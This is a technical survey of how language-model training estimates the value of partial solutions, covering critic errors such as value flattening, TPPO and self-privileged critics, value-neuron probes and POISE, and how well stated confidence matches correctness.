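In every domain, running the policy twice from a state gave a better estimate of the state's value than the critic did. Noise in the reference values explains only part of the critic's error. The expected error of a single continuation is twice the average of V(1 − V). On number-heavy problems that error was 0.223, which implies an average V(1 − V) of about 0.11. With references from 20 continuations, a perfect critic would have an error of about 0.06, while the trained critic's error was 0.159. Chen and colleagues got better estimates by averaging the rewards of attempts that had passed through similar states. When they judged similarity by the policy's hidden states, the error in general mathematics fell from 0.187 to 0.145.

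A group average is the same for every state of every attempt at a problem, so it reflects the difficulty of the problem but gives no information about the steps of a solution. A critic that only reproduces this average cannot help assign credit within a response.

### Pooled and within-response association

A critic whose estimate never changes within a response can still do well on the usual statistics. Suppose the policy solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and the critic always outputs the success rate for the problem. Within each response, the true value is sometimes 0.1 above that rate and sometimes 0.1 below it. Pooled over all states, this critic has an AUROC of 0.90, an explained variance of 0.64 and a correlation of 0.97 with the true values. Even if its estimate moved by 0.02 in the wrong direction every time the true value changed, the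 pooled correlation would still be 0.96. The true values differ so much more between problems than within a response that the pooled statistics barely reflect the critic's errors within a response.

Unlike a group average, a critic's estimate can also distinguish better from worse attempts at the same problem. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) gives evidence that some critics do this. Its critic separated correct from incorrect responses with an AUROC of 0.94 on attempts from an early policy and 0.96 on attempts from the final one, but those figures pool different problems. Within a single problem, the AUROC was still 0.79 to 0.84 among attempts that had reached the length limit. Critics therefore do not always collapse to the group average, though they did in the experiments of Chen and colleagues. These results concern whole attempts, however, and a critic can have the right average estimate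 for an attempt but miss the step where it went wrong. The method also needs to calibrate the scale of the critic's output on a small sample of attempts before using it to train a policy.

Li and colleagues separate the two kinds of error with a simple identity. Let v be the critic's estimates along a response, q the true values, and v̄ and q̄ their averages over that response. Then

average of (v − q)² = (v̄ − q̄)² + average of [(v − v̄) − (q − q̄)]²

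The first term on the right is the error in level, and the second is the error in the changes. Suppose the true value of a response is 0.6 for the first half and 0.1 for the second, and a critic gives 0.35 throughout. Its error in level is zero, but its squared error in the changes is 0.0625. Reporting the two terms separately would show that the critic misses the drop in value within the response, which a pooled correlation can hide.

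### Value flattening

Li and colleagues named this fault *value flattening* after finding it in Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that they trained on competition mathematics. The measured value often jumped between neighbouring checkpoints in a response, while the critic's estimate barely moved or moved the wrong way. As training went on, the critic's average estimate for a response became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the share of the variation in its estimates that lay within responses shrank. A researcher who watched only the AUROC would have concluded that the critic was improving.

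They trace part of the problem to the critic's training loss, in which the final reward R is the target for all T states of a response. Each error can be written as v_t − R = (v̄ − R) + (v_t − v̄). Squaring this and averaging over the response leaves no cross term, because the deviations v_t − v̄ add up to zero:

(1/T) Σ (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (v_t − v̄)²

The first term measures how well the average estimate fits the outcome. The second penalises any variation in the estimates within the response, whether or not that variation is correct. Suppose the response that fell from 0.6 to 0.1 ends in a wrong answer. A critic with the exact values has a loss of 0.1225 + 0.0625 = 0.185, while a critic that gives 0.35 throughout has a loss of 0.1225.

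Averaged over all possible continuations, squared error is smallest for the exact values, so the loss does not favor flat critics in general. Suppose a state is worth 0.5, and the next step raises the value to 0.9 or lowers it to 0.1 with equal probability. Over many responses, a critic with exact values has an average loss of 0.17 on these two states, while a critic that always gives 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The flat critic's lower loss on the failed response came from an unfair advantage, since its estimate for the first half already allowed for a mistake in the second.

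The penalty can therefore do harm only while the critic has not learned which steps change the value. This is often the case, because a state deep in a long response usually occurs only once in the training data, with a single noisy target. Li and colleagues add a second cause. Neighbouring states differ by one token and have similar hidden representations in the critic, so training on all of them repeats nearly the same update many times and pulls their estimates together.

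Li and colleagues looked for the same flattening in FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal without falling into holes. The value of a square is the probability of reaching the goal from it, so the critic's values can be compared with the true ones for every square. As the researchers enlarged the grid without changing the training settings, the critic's values became smoother across the grid and less accurate. Flattening is therefore not limited to language. But a larger grid also leaves less experience for each square, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the variance penalty from that of a shortage of data.

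The proposed remedy is to train the critic on only three states per response, at 30%, 60% and 90% of its length, with a fourth at 95% for long responses. This reduced the squared error in the changes by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three main positions, but the gains may be smaller at positions where the critic was not trained. The policy's average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 37.6% with ordinary PPO to 45.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 48.5% to 50.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

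The experiments on the number and placement of these states only partly fit the proposed causes. Three, four or eight well-spaced states per response worked well, while 16 or 64 did little better than training on every token. But three states at random positions gave an accuracy of 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO. Those positions are about a quarter of a response apart on average, farther than eight evenly spaced ones, so they should have helped if thinning out the training states were enough to prevent flattening. Covering the ending also seems to matter. Adding the state 95% of the way through the response raised accuracy from 44.1% to 45.6% and cut the rate of repetitive text from 18.3% to 1.1%.

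### The direction of changes

*TPPO* tests whether the critic's estimate at least moves in the right direction. In one example, a response wrongly claims that x = 0 is the only solution. The measured value drops by 0.992 at that step, but the critic's estimate rises by 0.036.

For the systematic test, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model. At each of five checkpoints, they sampled eight responses to each of 64 prompts and ran 128 continuations from nine positions in every response. *Sign accuracy* is the share of changes in the measured success rate between neighbouring positions for which the critic's estimate moves in the same direction. Guessing gives 50%, and the critic scored 50.3% at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last.

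A figure below 50% is odd, since reversing every predicted change would then make the critic more accurate. The last checkpoint had 1,991 nonzero measured changes. If they were independent, 45.9% would be more than three standard errors below chance, but changes within a response are not independent. One possible cause is that the critic's estimates tend to drift down over a response while the measured values more often rise, which would make the two disagree more than half the time. The accuracies at the first and last checkpoints also describe different kinds of cases, since 67.5% of the intervals between positions had a nonzero measured change at the first checkpoint and only 48.6% did at the last.

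The proposed remedy changes how the critic computes its estimates. By Bayes' rule, each token multiplies the odds of success by a likelihood ratio:

V(sₜ₊₁)/(1 − V(sₜ₊₁)) = V(sₜ)/(1 − V(sₜ)) × Pr(token | success)/Pr(token | failure)

When the value falls from 0.6 to 0.1, as in the calculus example, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.11. The step is 13.5 times as likely in attempts that fail as in attempts that succeed. Changes in log-odds add up, so the TPPO critic outputs one increment per token, sums the increments so far and converts the total into a probability. A standard critic makes a separate prediction for each state. TPPO still learns only from final outcomes, and its increments are not guaranteed to match the true likelihood ratios.

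To compare the three critics fairly, the researchers trained them all on the same fixed policy. Two used cross-entropy, a loss that penalizes confident errors more heavily than squared error does. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Critic | Sign accuracy, all nonzero changes | Sign accuracy, changes larger than one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared error | 50.5% (49.2–51.8) | 51.2% (49.6–52.7) |
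| Standard, cross-entropy | 50.7% (49.3–52.1) | 51.1% (49.5–52.7) |
| TPPO, cross-entropy | 52.7% (51.7–53.8) | 53.9% (52.6–55.3) |

Neither standard critic can be distinguished from guessing. The interval for TPPO excludes 50%, so its estimates contain some information about direction. TPPO outperforms the standard critic with the same loss by 2.0 percentage points. If the two critics' errors are independent, the 95% interval for that difference is about 0.2 to 3.8 points, so the gain is statistically significant but small.

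Noise in the references lowers all of these accuracies, but not by enough to change the conclusion. If all the true changes were 0.05 in size, estimates from 128 continuations would have the wrong sign about 21% of the time. A measured sign accuracy of 52.7% would then correspond to about 55% against the true directions. Removing the smallest measured changes should raise a good critic's accuracy substantially, and in this example a perfect critic's would rise from 79% to 92%. TPPO's accuracy rose only from 52.7% to 53.9%.

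### Small gains in tracking, large gains on benchmarks

Policies trained with TPPO were more accurate on average across seven mathematics tests than policies trained with ordinary PPO, at 41.6% against 34.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and 45.9% against 37.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one. It is unclear whether better tracking of value caused these gains of 7.0 and 8.4 points. Small improvements in credit could add up over many updates, and the lead in sign accuracy was larger during full training, at 3.9 to 6.8 points over the last four checkpoints. But that comparison tested each critic on its own policy's responses. Its intervals are also probably somewhat too narrow, because they came from resampling responses even though each prompt had eight.

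Other results in the paper weaken the link, since training can evidently improve for reasons other than better tracking. Giving the standard critic the cross-entropy loss also improved the trained policy, although this change had made no measurable difference to sign accuracy when the policy was fixed.

The paper's largest diagnostic gain is hard to interpret. The paper measures how often each advantage has the same sign as the one computed from the Monte Carlo reference, and TPPO's agreement was 15 to 20 points higher than PPO's. With λ = 1, the advantage is R − V. Because TPPO's value estimates always lie between 0 and 1, its advantages are positive for every right answer and negative for every wrong one, however poor the estimates are. The reference advantages have the same signs except where all the continuations had the same outcome as the original response. There the reference advantage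 is exactly zero, which counts as a disagreement. TPPO's score therefore depends only on how many of these states its policy's responses contain. They appear to have contained fewer than PPO's, since the share of intervals with a nonzero change was 14 to 20 points higher, about the size of the reported gain. TPPO also scored higher than PPO on cosine similarity, which takes the size of the advantages into account.

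Benchmark results also depend on conditions that have nothing to do with the accuracy of the critic. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO with GRPO, which has no critic, in more than 1,200 training runs. They describe each method by two numbers. The alignment c is the cosine of the angle between the method's average update and the ideal one, and the noise scale ν measures how much single updates scatter. With a batch of B responses, the expected cosine is approximately

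c / √(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch reduces noise but cannot raise the expected cosine above c. Suppose a flawed critic gives c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while training without a critic gives c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 64 responses per batch, the critic helps, raising the expected cosine from 0.25 to 0.50. With 4,096 responses, it lowers the expected cosine from 0.90 to 0.79.

The training runs broadly followed this pattern, with PPO generally leading when batches were small. On mathematics problems, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic when batches reached about 1,000 responses, and matched the version that relied least on its critic at 256. In the hardest simulated control task, a running robot with 200 steps per episode, PPO that relied less on its critic still led at the largest batch tested. A benchmark gain at a single batch size is therefore weak evidence about how accurate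 a critic is. Training time also matters. Shan and colleagues found that the advantage of a standard pretrained critic over methods without one shrank during training, until its policy was only marginally better.

### A critic that can compare attempts

A critic for a hard problem has to judge a partial solution without having the answer. *Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes this easier by adding two other attempts at the same problem to the critic's input. Where possible, one is a success and the other a failure, and each is labeled. If all the other attempts failed, the critic also gets the correct answer. The policy receives none of this information, so it can still work without it after training. The paper calls the critic "self-privileged" because the extra information comes mostly from the policy's own attempts.

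The other attempts are presented as information that a state lacks. Strictly, the value depends only on the state and the policy, so the same Monte Carlo reference is the right standard for both critics. The other attempts reduce how much of the problem the critic has to solve itself.

Liang and colleagues tested both critics after 250 training steps on Qwen3-8B, with 128 prompts and references from 256 continuations. These are the approximate results at the last position tested in a response:

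| Measure | Ordinary critic | Self-privileged critic |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error against the reference | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Successful response ranked above a failed one | 78% | 94% |
| Best state chosen among attempts at one problem, adjusted for guessing | 15% | 50% |

The last measure included only sets of states whose reference values differed by more than twice the estimated uncertainty. This avoids the weakness of the earlier five-step test, in which noise could decide which step counted as best.

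Late in a response, the critic may be able to do well by comparing the answer with the one in a successful attempt, or with the correct answer if it has been given that. The 94% therefore partly measures answer checking. For training the policy, though, the correct answer alone was less useful than labelled attempts. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, average benchmark accuracy was 50.3% when the critic was given labelled attempts, 44.1% when it was given the attempts without labels, 45.6% when it was given only the correct answer, and 43.5% with an ordinary critic.

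The extra input also made up for a much smaller network. A self-privileged critic with 0.6 billion parameters had an explained variance of 0.655, compared with 0.446 for an ordinary critic with 4 billion parameters, the same size as the policy.

Tracking within a response improved much less than ranking between responses. Liang and colleagues correlated the critic's change at each reasoning step with the measured change. For the two most common types of step, analysis and calculation, the correlation was close to zero for the ordinary critic and about 0.2 for the self-privileged one. Noise in the measured success rates is unlikely to explain such low correlations. With 256 continuations per state and success rates near 0.5, a perfect critic would reach a correlation of about 0.75 even if the true changes had a standard deviation of only 0.05.

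## Value and confidence read from hidden states

A critic estimates the chance of success with a separate network, often as large as the policy. A probe needs far less computation because it reads hidden states that the policy has already computed. If a probe predicts success on new questions, the hidden states must contain information about success. The probe's output may still not be a calibrated probability, and the policy may not use the information. Researchers have good evidence that the information is there, but much less evidence that probes are calibrated or that policies use it.

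### How a value probe works

Each layer of a language model updates a list of numbers for every token in the text. This list is the *residual stream*, and a probe usually reads it at one layer. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers and a list of 3,584 numbers for each token. Some papers call each position in the list a neuron.

Training and testing a simple probe takes four steps.

1. Let the policy answer many questions, and mark each answer right (1) or wrong (0).
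2. Record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, such as the last token of the question.
3. Fit a small model that predicts the mark from the hidden state.
4. Test it on questions that played no part in the fitting.

The simplest such model is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

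The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the further a hidden state lies along it, the higher the predicted chance of success.

A probe applied to the last token of the question can only estimate the value of the starting state, which reflects how hard the question is for this policy. Applied to the last token of the response, it can also detect signs that the finished answer is right or wrong.

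In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained language models to predict whether they could answer a question correctly. The predictions partly generalized to new tasks but were poorly calibrated there.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The probes used the model's hidden state after it had read the question and before it had generated any tokens. The models came from three open families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on general trivia also predicted success on other kinds of factual questions, and they did better than the models' stated confidence.

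This transfer makes it unlikely that the probes had learned only the quirks of one dataset. But a probe could learn features that make a question hard for almost any model, such as an obscure subject. One way to test for self-knowledge is to check whether a probe trained on one model predicts that model's mistakes better than it predicts another model's.

### A small set of value neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, argue that a very small share of neurons carries the value. Their probe is a two-layer network that reads the hidden state at one layer and outputs a single number. They train it on every state of a response by minimising the sum of squared TD errors:

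Loss = E[Σ δₜ²], where δₜ = γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), and at the last state δ = R − V(s)

This moves the last estimate towards the outcome R and each earlier estimate towards the next one. The discount γ is 1 if a later reward counts as much as an earlier one.

Minimizing this loss as written also makes the estimates too moderate. Suppose a starting state leads with equal probability to a state that always succeeds or one that always fails. Their true values are 1 and 0, but the loss is smallest at 0.75 and 0.25, because smaller differences from the starting state's estimate of 0.5 also reduce it. Standard TD learning avoids this by treating the later estimate as fixed during each update.

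After training the probe, Xu and colleagues test it at the end of the question, just before the response begins. They then rank the neurons by the total size of the probe's weights on them and remove the lowest-ranked ones without retraining. In layers 2 to 4 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUROC stayed about the same or rose slightly, even with fewer than 1% of the model's 5,120 neurons left. Models from the Llama, Gemma and Phi families gave similar results. Xu and colleagues call the remaining neurons *value neurons*.

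The pruning test shows that a few neurons are enough for this probe. Other neurons may carry the same information, since hidden states are often redundant. Training a new probe on the discarded 99% of neurons would test that.

### Question length as a rival explanation

Xu and colleagues compared their probe with question length, which can be measured without access to the model. The average AUROC was 0.67 for the value neurons, 0.62 for question length and 0.52 for stated confidence. Stated confidence was hardly better than guessing, so even a weak signal such as question length can beat it.

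The lead of 0.05 over question length could still reflect a useful signal. Suppose the probe combined question length with one other, independent signal, and all the scores followed normal distributions with equal spread. The other signal alone would then need an AUROC of about 0.62, the same as length. But it could be another surface feature, such as the topic. The early layers make this more plausible, because by layers 2 to 4 the network has done little of the computation needed to solve a problem, but enough to detect what kind of problem it is.

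Part of the lead may also come from the choice of pruning ratio. Xu and colleagues tried 15 ratios and report results at the "optimal" one, but they describe no separate data for choosing it. They trained the probe on 80% of each dataset and validated it on the other 20%, which is 100 problems for MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. If the model solves 75 of those 100, an AUROC of 0.67 has a standard error of about 0.06.

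Picking the highest of 15 noisy AUROCs biases the result upward. The AUROCs at different ratios are correlated because they come from the same problems and overlapping sets of neurons. If their chance errors had a correlation of 0.9, picking the highest would add about 0.03 on average, more than half the lead over question length. Averaging over models and datasets would not remove this bias if the best ratio were picked separately for each result. Question length involves no such choice, so its AUROC of 0.62 does not have this bias.

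A transfer test checks whether a probe works beyond the dataset it was trained on. Xu and colleagues trained a probe on MATH500 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and applied it to GSM8K, which has easier school problems.

| Estimate on GSM8K | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Value neurons, trained on MATH500 | 0.692 |
| Question length | 0.661 |
| Linear probe of the kind used by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | 0.641 |
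| Stated confidence | 0.640 |
| Probability of the first token | 0.570 |

Question length had a higher AUROC than everything else tested except the value neurons, which led it by 0.031. That lead could be due to chance. Even if the test used all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, each AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.02 for a model that solves about 90% of them.

The first version of the paper compared the probe with success rates measured from 32 attempts at each MATH500 problem. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the Spearman correlation was 0.47 for the value neurons, 0.46 for the linear probe, which reads all the neurons, and 0.08 for the model's stated confidence. Both probes gave much more information about the success rate than stated confidence did, and the linear probe did so without TD training or a search for special neurons.

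Xu and colleagues also found that probes trained on different datasets select many of the same neurons. At layer 3 of the 14-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of neurons for GSM8K and for ARC, a set of school science questions, had an overlap of more than 0.6. Overlap is the number of shared neurons divided by the number in at least one of the two sets, so about 38 of the 51 neurons in each set were the same. The selected neurons also overlapped between a 7-billion-parameter base model and a version trained by reinforcement learning, at 0.283 compared with 0.005 for random selection.

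This suggests that training with rewards did not create the value neurons, but it does not show that they are dedicated to value. Some neurons have unusually large activations on almost any input, and these tend to be the same neurons across datasets and after further training. A probe could select them repeatedly because plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input.

### Zeroing the value neurons

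A hidden state can contain information that does not affect the model's answer. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two kinds of linear probe on the same hidden states, one that predicts the correct option and one that predicts the option the model will choose. Probes for the correct option were right more often than the model on every benchmark and in both model families tested. Probes for the model's choice often exceeded 90% accuracy. The results show that a probe can extract a correct answer that the model does not give, though some of the advantage over the model may come from training the probe on labeled answers, which can reveal patterns in a dataset.

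Researchers can test whether a policy depends on certain neurons by changing them while the policy runs and observing the effect. Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons (about 36) to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and compared this with zeroing the same number of random neurons. Without intervention, the model solved 75.2% of the MATH500 problems.

| Layer | Accuracy with value neurons zeroed | Accuracy with random neurons zeroed |
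|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% |

The effect is far too large to be due to chance, so the model depends on these neurons to solve the problems. But the effect does not show that the model uses them as estimates of value. A neuron that correlates with success may also do something else that the computation relies on, and removing it would then ruin the answer even if the model never uses an estimate of its own success.

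Factual recall changed little under the same kind of intervention, so the model did not break down completely. Milder general damage is still possible, because it could go unnoticed in short factual answers but ruin long mathematical solutions. For example, if zeroing gave each token an extra 0.44% chance of a fatal mistake, accuracy on 300-token solutions would fall from 75% to 20%, while only about 2% of correct five-token factual answers would be lost.

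Large activations are another possible explanation. Setting a neuron to zero is a bigger change if its usual value is far from zero, so a random choice of neurons is a weak control. Xu and colleagues therefore ran further controls in layer 2, using features that other researchers had identified as unusual or important. Of these controls, zeroing "rogue dimensions", a few neurons that dominate measures of similarity between hidden states, had the largest effect. It cut accuracy on MATH500 by 9.4 percentage points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. Removing "massive activations", a few extremely large values, had almost no effect. Zeroing the value neurons found on mathematics also lowered accuracy on other benchmarks, from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K and from 82.2% to 66.2% on ARC.

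These controls make it less likely that a few well-known outliers explain the whole effect. But the value neurons overlap with high-activation neurons, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge as a possible confound. They also list the probe's stability across attempts as an open problem and call the intervention results preliminary. They credit Nell Watson, who ran an independent pre-registered replication, with improving their understanding of the results.

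The experiment would be better if the control used random neurons with similar activation sizes and the intervention set each neuron to its average value instead of zero. Using the average would remove the neuron's information about the current problem but keep its usual activation level.

An even better test would raise or lower the probe's estimate without damaging the model's ability to solve problems. If the policy uses the estimate, lowering it should make the policy check its work, try another approach or abstain more often. As a similar next step, Xu and colleagues suggest steering these neurons and measuring both the probe's predictions and the model's performance. Until someone does this, the zeroing results are good evidence that the model depends on the neurons, but weak evidence that it uses them to represent value.

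### The dopamine neurons

Dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is larger than expected and less when it is smaller. Xu and colleagues looked for neurons in a language model that respond similarly to TD errors. They use the biological names as a functional analogy and do not claim a biological correspondence.

The first version of the paper relied on examples, such as neuron 1517 in layer 5 of the 14-billion-parameter model. On a problem with a low initial value, the neuron's activity rose sharply around the 300th token, when the model reached a key conclusion. On a problem with a high initial value, it fell between the 400th and 600th tokens, when the model made a mistake. Xu and colleagues had selected 50 neurons per layer for showing this pattern, so it is unsurprising that they do. They acknowledge that quantitative tests were still needed.

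The later version measures a Spearman correlation between the neural signal and the TD error of each reasoning step. It averages the activity over a paragraph and includes only steps whose absolute TD error exceeds a threshold. The main experiments use a threshold of 0.3, and a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model varies it.

| Smallest TD error kept | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
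| Average Spearman correlation | 0.152 | 0.267 | 0.281 | 0.193 |

With a threshold of 0.3, only large rises and large falls in value remain, so the correlation mostly measures how well the signal separates the two. If rises and falls are equally common and the sizes within each group are ignored, a correlation of 0.281 means that the signal is higher for a randomly chosen rise than for a randomly chosen fall about 66% of the time. This is better than guessing, but far too low to judge individual steps reliably.

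Removing the middle of a distribution can also greatly increase a correlation. Suppose TD errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.15, and their Pearson correlation with the signal is 0.12 over all steps. Keeping only errors above 0.3 in size leaves about 5% of the steps, and the correlation among them rises to 0.28 even though the signal has not changed.

In that simple model, a higher threshold would always give a higher correlation, but the observed correlation fell from 0.281 to 0.193 when the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.4, perhaps because few steps were left. Choosing 0.3 because it gave the best of four results also inflates the 0.281 a little, unless other data confirm it.

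The threshold limits how well the correlation predicts these neurons' usefulness for monitoring. A program that reads them during a run cannot select the steps with large TD errors in advance, since those are the steps it is meant to detect, so the correlation over all steps matters more. TD errors calculated from a probe are also only estimates. Monte Carlo reference values before and after a step would provide an independent measure of the change in value.

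In one experiment, the signal helped choose between reasoning steps. When a probe trained on MATH500 guided the search of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 90.7% for both ordinary decoding and random guidance, and 92.8% for an existing method of scoring steps. An outside program can therefore benefit from the information even if the model does not use it.

Xu and colleagues also zeroed the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers and found that neuron 1517 lost its characteristic peaks and dips. Zeroing a random 20% of neurons changed its activity much less. They take this as evidence that the two kinds of neuron are connected. But zeroing only 1% of the value neurons in one layer ruined the smaller model's accuracy, so zeroing 20% probably disrupts much of the activity in later layers, including that of neurons unrelated to reward.

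*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) reports separate evidence of temporal-difference (TD) signals in a simpler setting. The researchers looked for these signals in sparse-autoencoder features of Llama 3 70B on three tasks that require learning from examples in the prompt. Learning which actions bring rewards in such a task is different from estimating one's own chance of solving a mathematics problem, so evidence of a TD signal in one setting does not establish one in the other.

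### A probe in place of a critic

A value probe can be useful in training even if the policy does not use the same information. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) proposes POISE, a training method that uses a linear probe to estimate the value of the prompt and subtracts that estimate from each reward as a baseline. Because the probe estimates the value of the prompt, it does not assign credit to individual steps.

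The method's main advantage is that it needs few attempts per prompt. GRPO's group average is more accurate with more attempts, but with a fixed number of responses B, more attempts per prompt means fewer different prompts. Choi and colleagues show that with m attempts per prompt and a fixed baseline, the variance of the training update is

Variance = (variance within prompts)/B + m · (variance between prompts)/B

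The second term grows with m, so the variance is lowest with one attempt per prompt. POISE uses two.

For each attempt, the probe takes as input the policy's hidden states near the end of the prompt and near the end of the reasoning, along with three averages of the policy's uncertainty about the next token. The version for Qwen3-4B has 5,123 inputs and is a linear regression with a small penalty on large weights.

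Hidden states near the end of an attempt may reveal whether its answer is right. If the training target included that attempt's own reward, the probe could lower its error by judging the answer instead of the difficulty of the prompt. With two attempts, half of the target would be the reward of the attempt that the probe is reading. Choi and colleagues therefore leave that reward out. With K attempts, the target for attempt i is the average of the others:

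V̂₋ᵢ = (1/(K − 1)) · Σ_(j≠i) rⱼ

Given the prompt, the attempts are independent, so whether attempt i succeeded cannot help the probe predict this target. The hidden states from attempt i can help only by providing more information about how hard the prompt is for the policy.

As a second precaution, when the method updates the policy, it computes the baseline for each attempt from the hidden states of the other attempt. If the baseline came from the same attempt and predicted its reward perfectly, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. Less accurate predictions would bias the update less obviously.

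Experiments on Qwen3-4B support this concern. The figures are average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Training method | Attempts per prompt | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | — | 25.8 |
| Probe reads the same attempt | 1 | 40.7 |
| Probe reads only the prompt | 1 | 47.5 |
| PPO with a full-size critic | 1 | 49.3 |
| POISE | 2 | 50.1 |

The fairest comparison is between the two probes that used one attempt per prompt. The probe that also took its own attempt as input had more information, but the policy trained with it scored 6.8 points lower. POISE scored only 0.8 points higher than PPO, but it does not require training a second large network.

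Choi and colleagues also tested the probe's accuracy directly. They trained the probe and a critic as large as the policy on the same attempts, then compared their predictions with the average reward of eight attempts at each new prompt. On mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B, the probe had a higher Pearson correlation and a lower mean absolute error than the critic. Across several domains and four models, including GPT-OSS-120B, the probe was competitive with the critic and often better.

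The comparison was unequal, as Choi and colleagues note, because the probe received the policy's hidden states and token-level uncertainty from an attempt, and the critic did not. The result shows that a probe that takes little compute can match a network that takes much more when the probe has richer inputs. It does not establish whether the policy's hidden states are a better source than a critic's own hidden states for the same text.

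Another experiment tested the probe's benefit in training by replacing its estimate with the actual reward of the other attempt and keeping everything else the same. With Qwen3-4B, POISE averaged 58.1 across 17 benchmarks, and the variant without the probe's estimate averaged 56.4. With OLMo-3-7B, the averages were 49.9 and 48.3. The estimated value was therefore a modestly better baseline than a single noisy reward in both models.

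### From a ranking to a probability

The results for value neurons are AUROCs and Spearman correlations, which are evidence that the neurons carry information about success but not that the value estimates are calibrated. Some details of the method could distort the scale of the estimates. A discount γ below 1 makes the estimates for early states too low, especially for long responses. Removing neurons without retraining the probe removes their contribution to its output, which can shift every prediction without changing the AUROC.

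The same problem arises when a probe is used on new questions. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 75.2% of MATH500 and 93.0% of GSM8K. If a probe's average prediction stayed at 0.75 on the easier GSM8K problems, it would be 0.18 too low, even if the probe ranked the problems perfectly. Changing the policy has a similar effect, and Xu and colleagues note that a probe may need retraining after a substantial change.

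POISE provides more evidence about scale, because its mean absolute error penalizes estimates that are too high or too low. A linear regression with a constant term also has no overall bias on its training data, because its average prediction equals the average target. Individual predictions can still be biased in ways that cancel out, such as overestimates on hard prompts and underestimates on easy ones.

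The policy usually improves during training, so the probe's estimates could lag behind because some of its data come from earlier, weaker versions of the policy. Choi and colleagues retrained the probe at every step and, every 40 steps, compared its estimates with the average of eight new attempts per prompt. Both the error and the correlation stayed stable, so any lag did not keep growing. The error is hard to interpret by itself, though, because an average of eight attempts is noisy. For a prompt with a true value of 0.5, even a perfect probe would have an average error of about 0.14. The stable error is therefore compatible with good calibration but does not establish it.

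Checking the calibration of the value neurons directly would need little new data. Xu and colleagues already had 32 attempts at each MATH500 problem in the validation set, but used them only to compare rankings. A reliability diagram based on those attempts would also test whether the predicted values match the observed success rates. If the predictions were too high or too low, a simple conversion fitted on separate problems might correct them without changing their order.

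## Stated confidence and token probabilities compared with correctness

Users of commercial models rarely have access to the hidden states that a probe needs, but they can see any confidence the model states and sometimes its token probabilities. To test these two signals, a researcher asks the model many questions with known answers, records both signals and grades each answer, then computes ECE and AUROC for each signal. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) follows this design and also tests confidence expressed in words and agreement between repeated samples.

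As with a probe, it matters when a model states its confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that before reasoning, the model can judge only the question, but afterwards it can also judge its finished work.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence in their answers averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%.

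That gap of 9 points depends heavily on the difficulty of the questions. In one of the six sets, LifeEval, a model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability. For a margin of 1 year, the models stated 34.2% on average, and the true figure was 9.6%. For 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. The same models can therefore look overconfident or underconfident, depending on the mix of questions.

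LifeEval compares confidence with a true probability instead of a single outcome, so a perfect estimator would have a correlation of 1. The average correlation was 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence rose almost one point for each point of added difficulty, which means its stated confidence hardly changed.

Michael and colleagues also planned to test token probabilities, but found a problem with using them for models that reason before answering. If the reasoning ends with "the answer should be C", the token C is nearly certain to follow, however weak the reasoning was. With that caveat, stated confidence had a similar or slightly lower ECE than token probabilities in the three models compared.

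### Why ECE and AUROC can disagree

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) tested several ways to estimate the confidence of activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's hidden states. The methods included token log-probabilities and a bootstrap.

| Method | Qwen3-8B: ECE | Qwen3-8B: AUROC | Gemma-2-9B: ECE | Gemma-2-9B: AUROC |
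|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.255 | 0.840 | 0.037 | 0.666 |
| Bootstrap | 0.057 | 0.829 | 0.177 | 0.724 |

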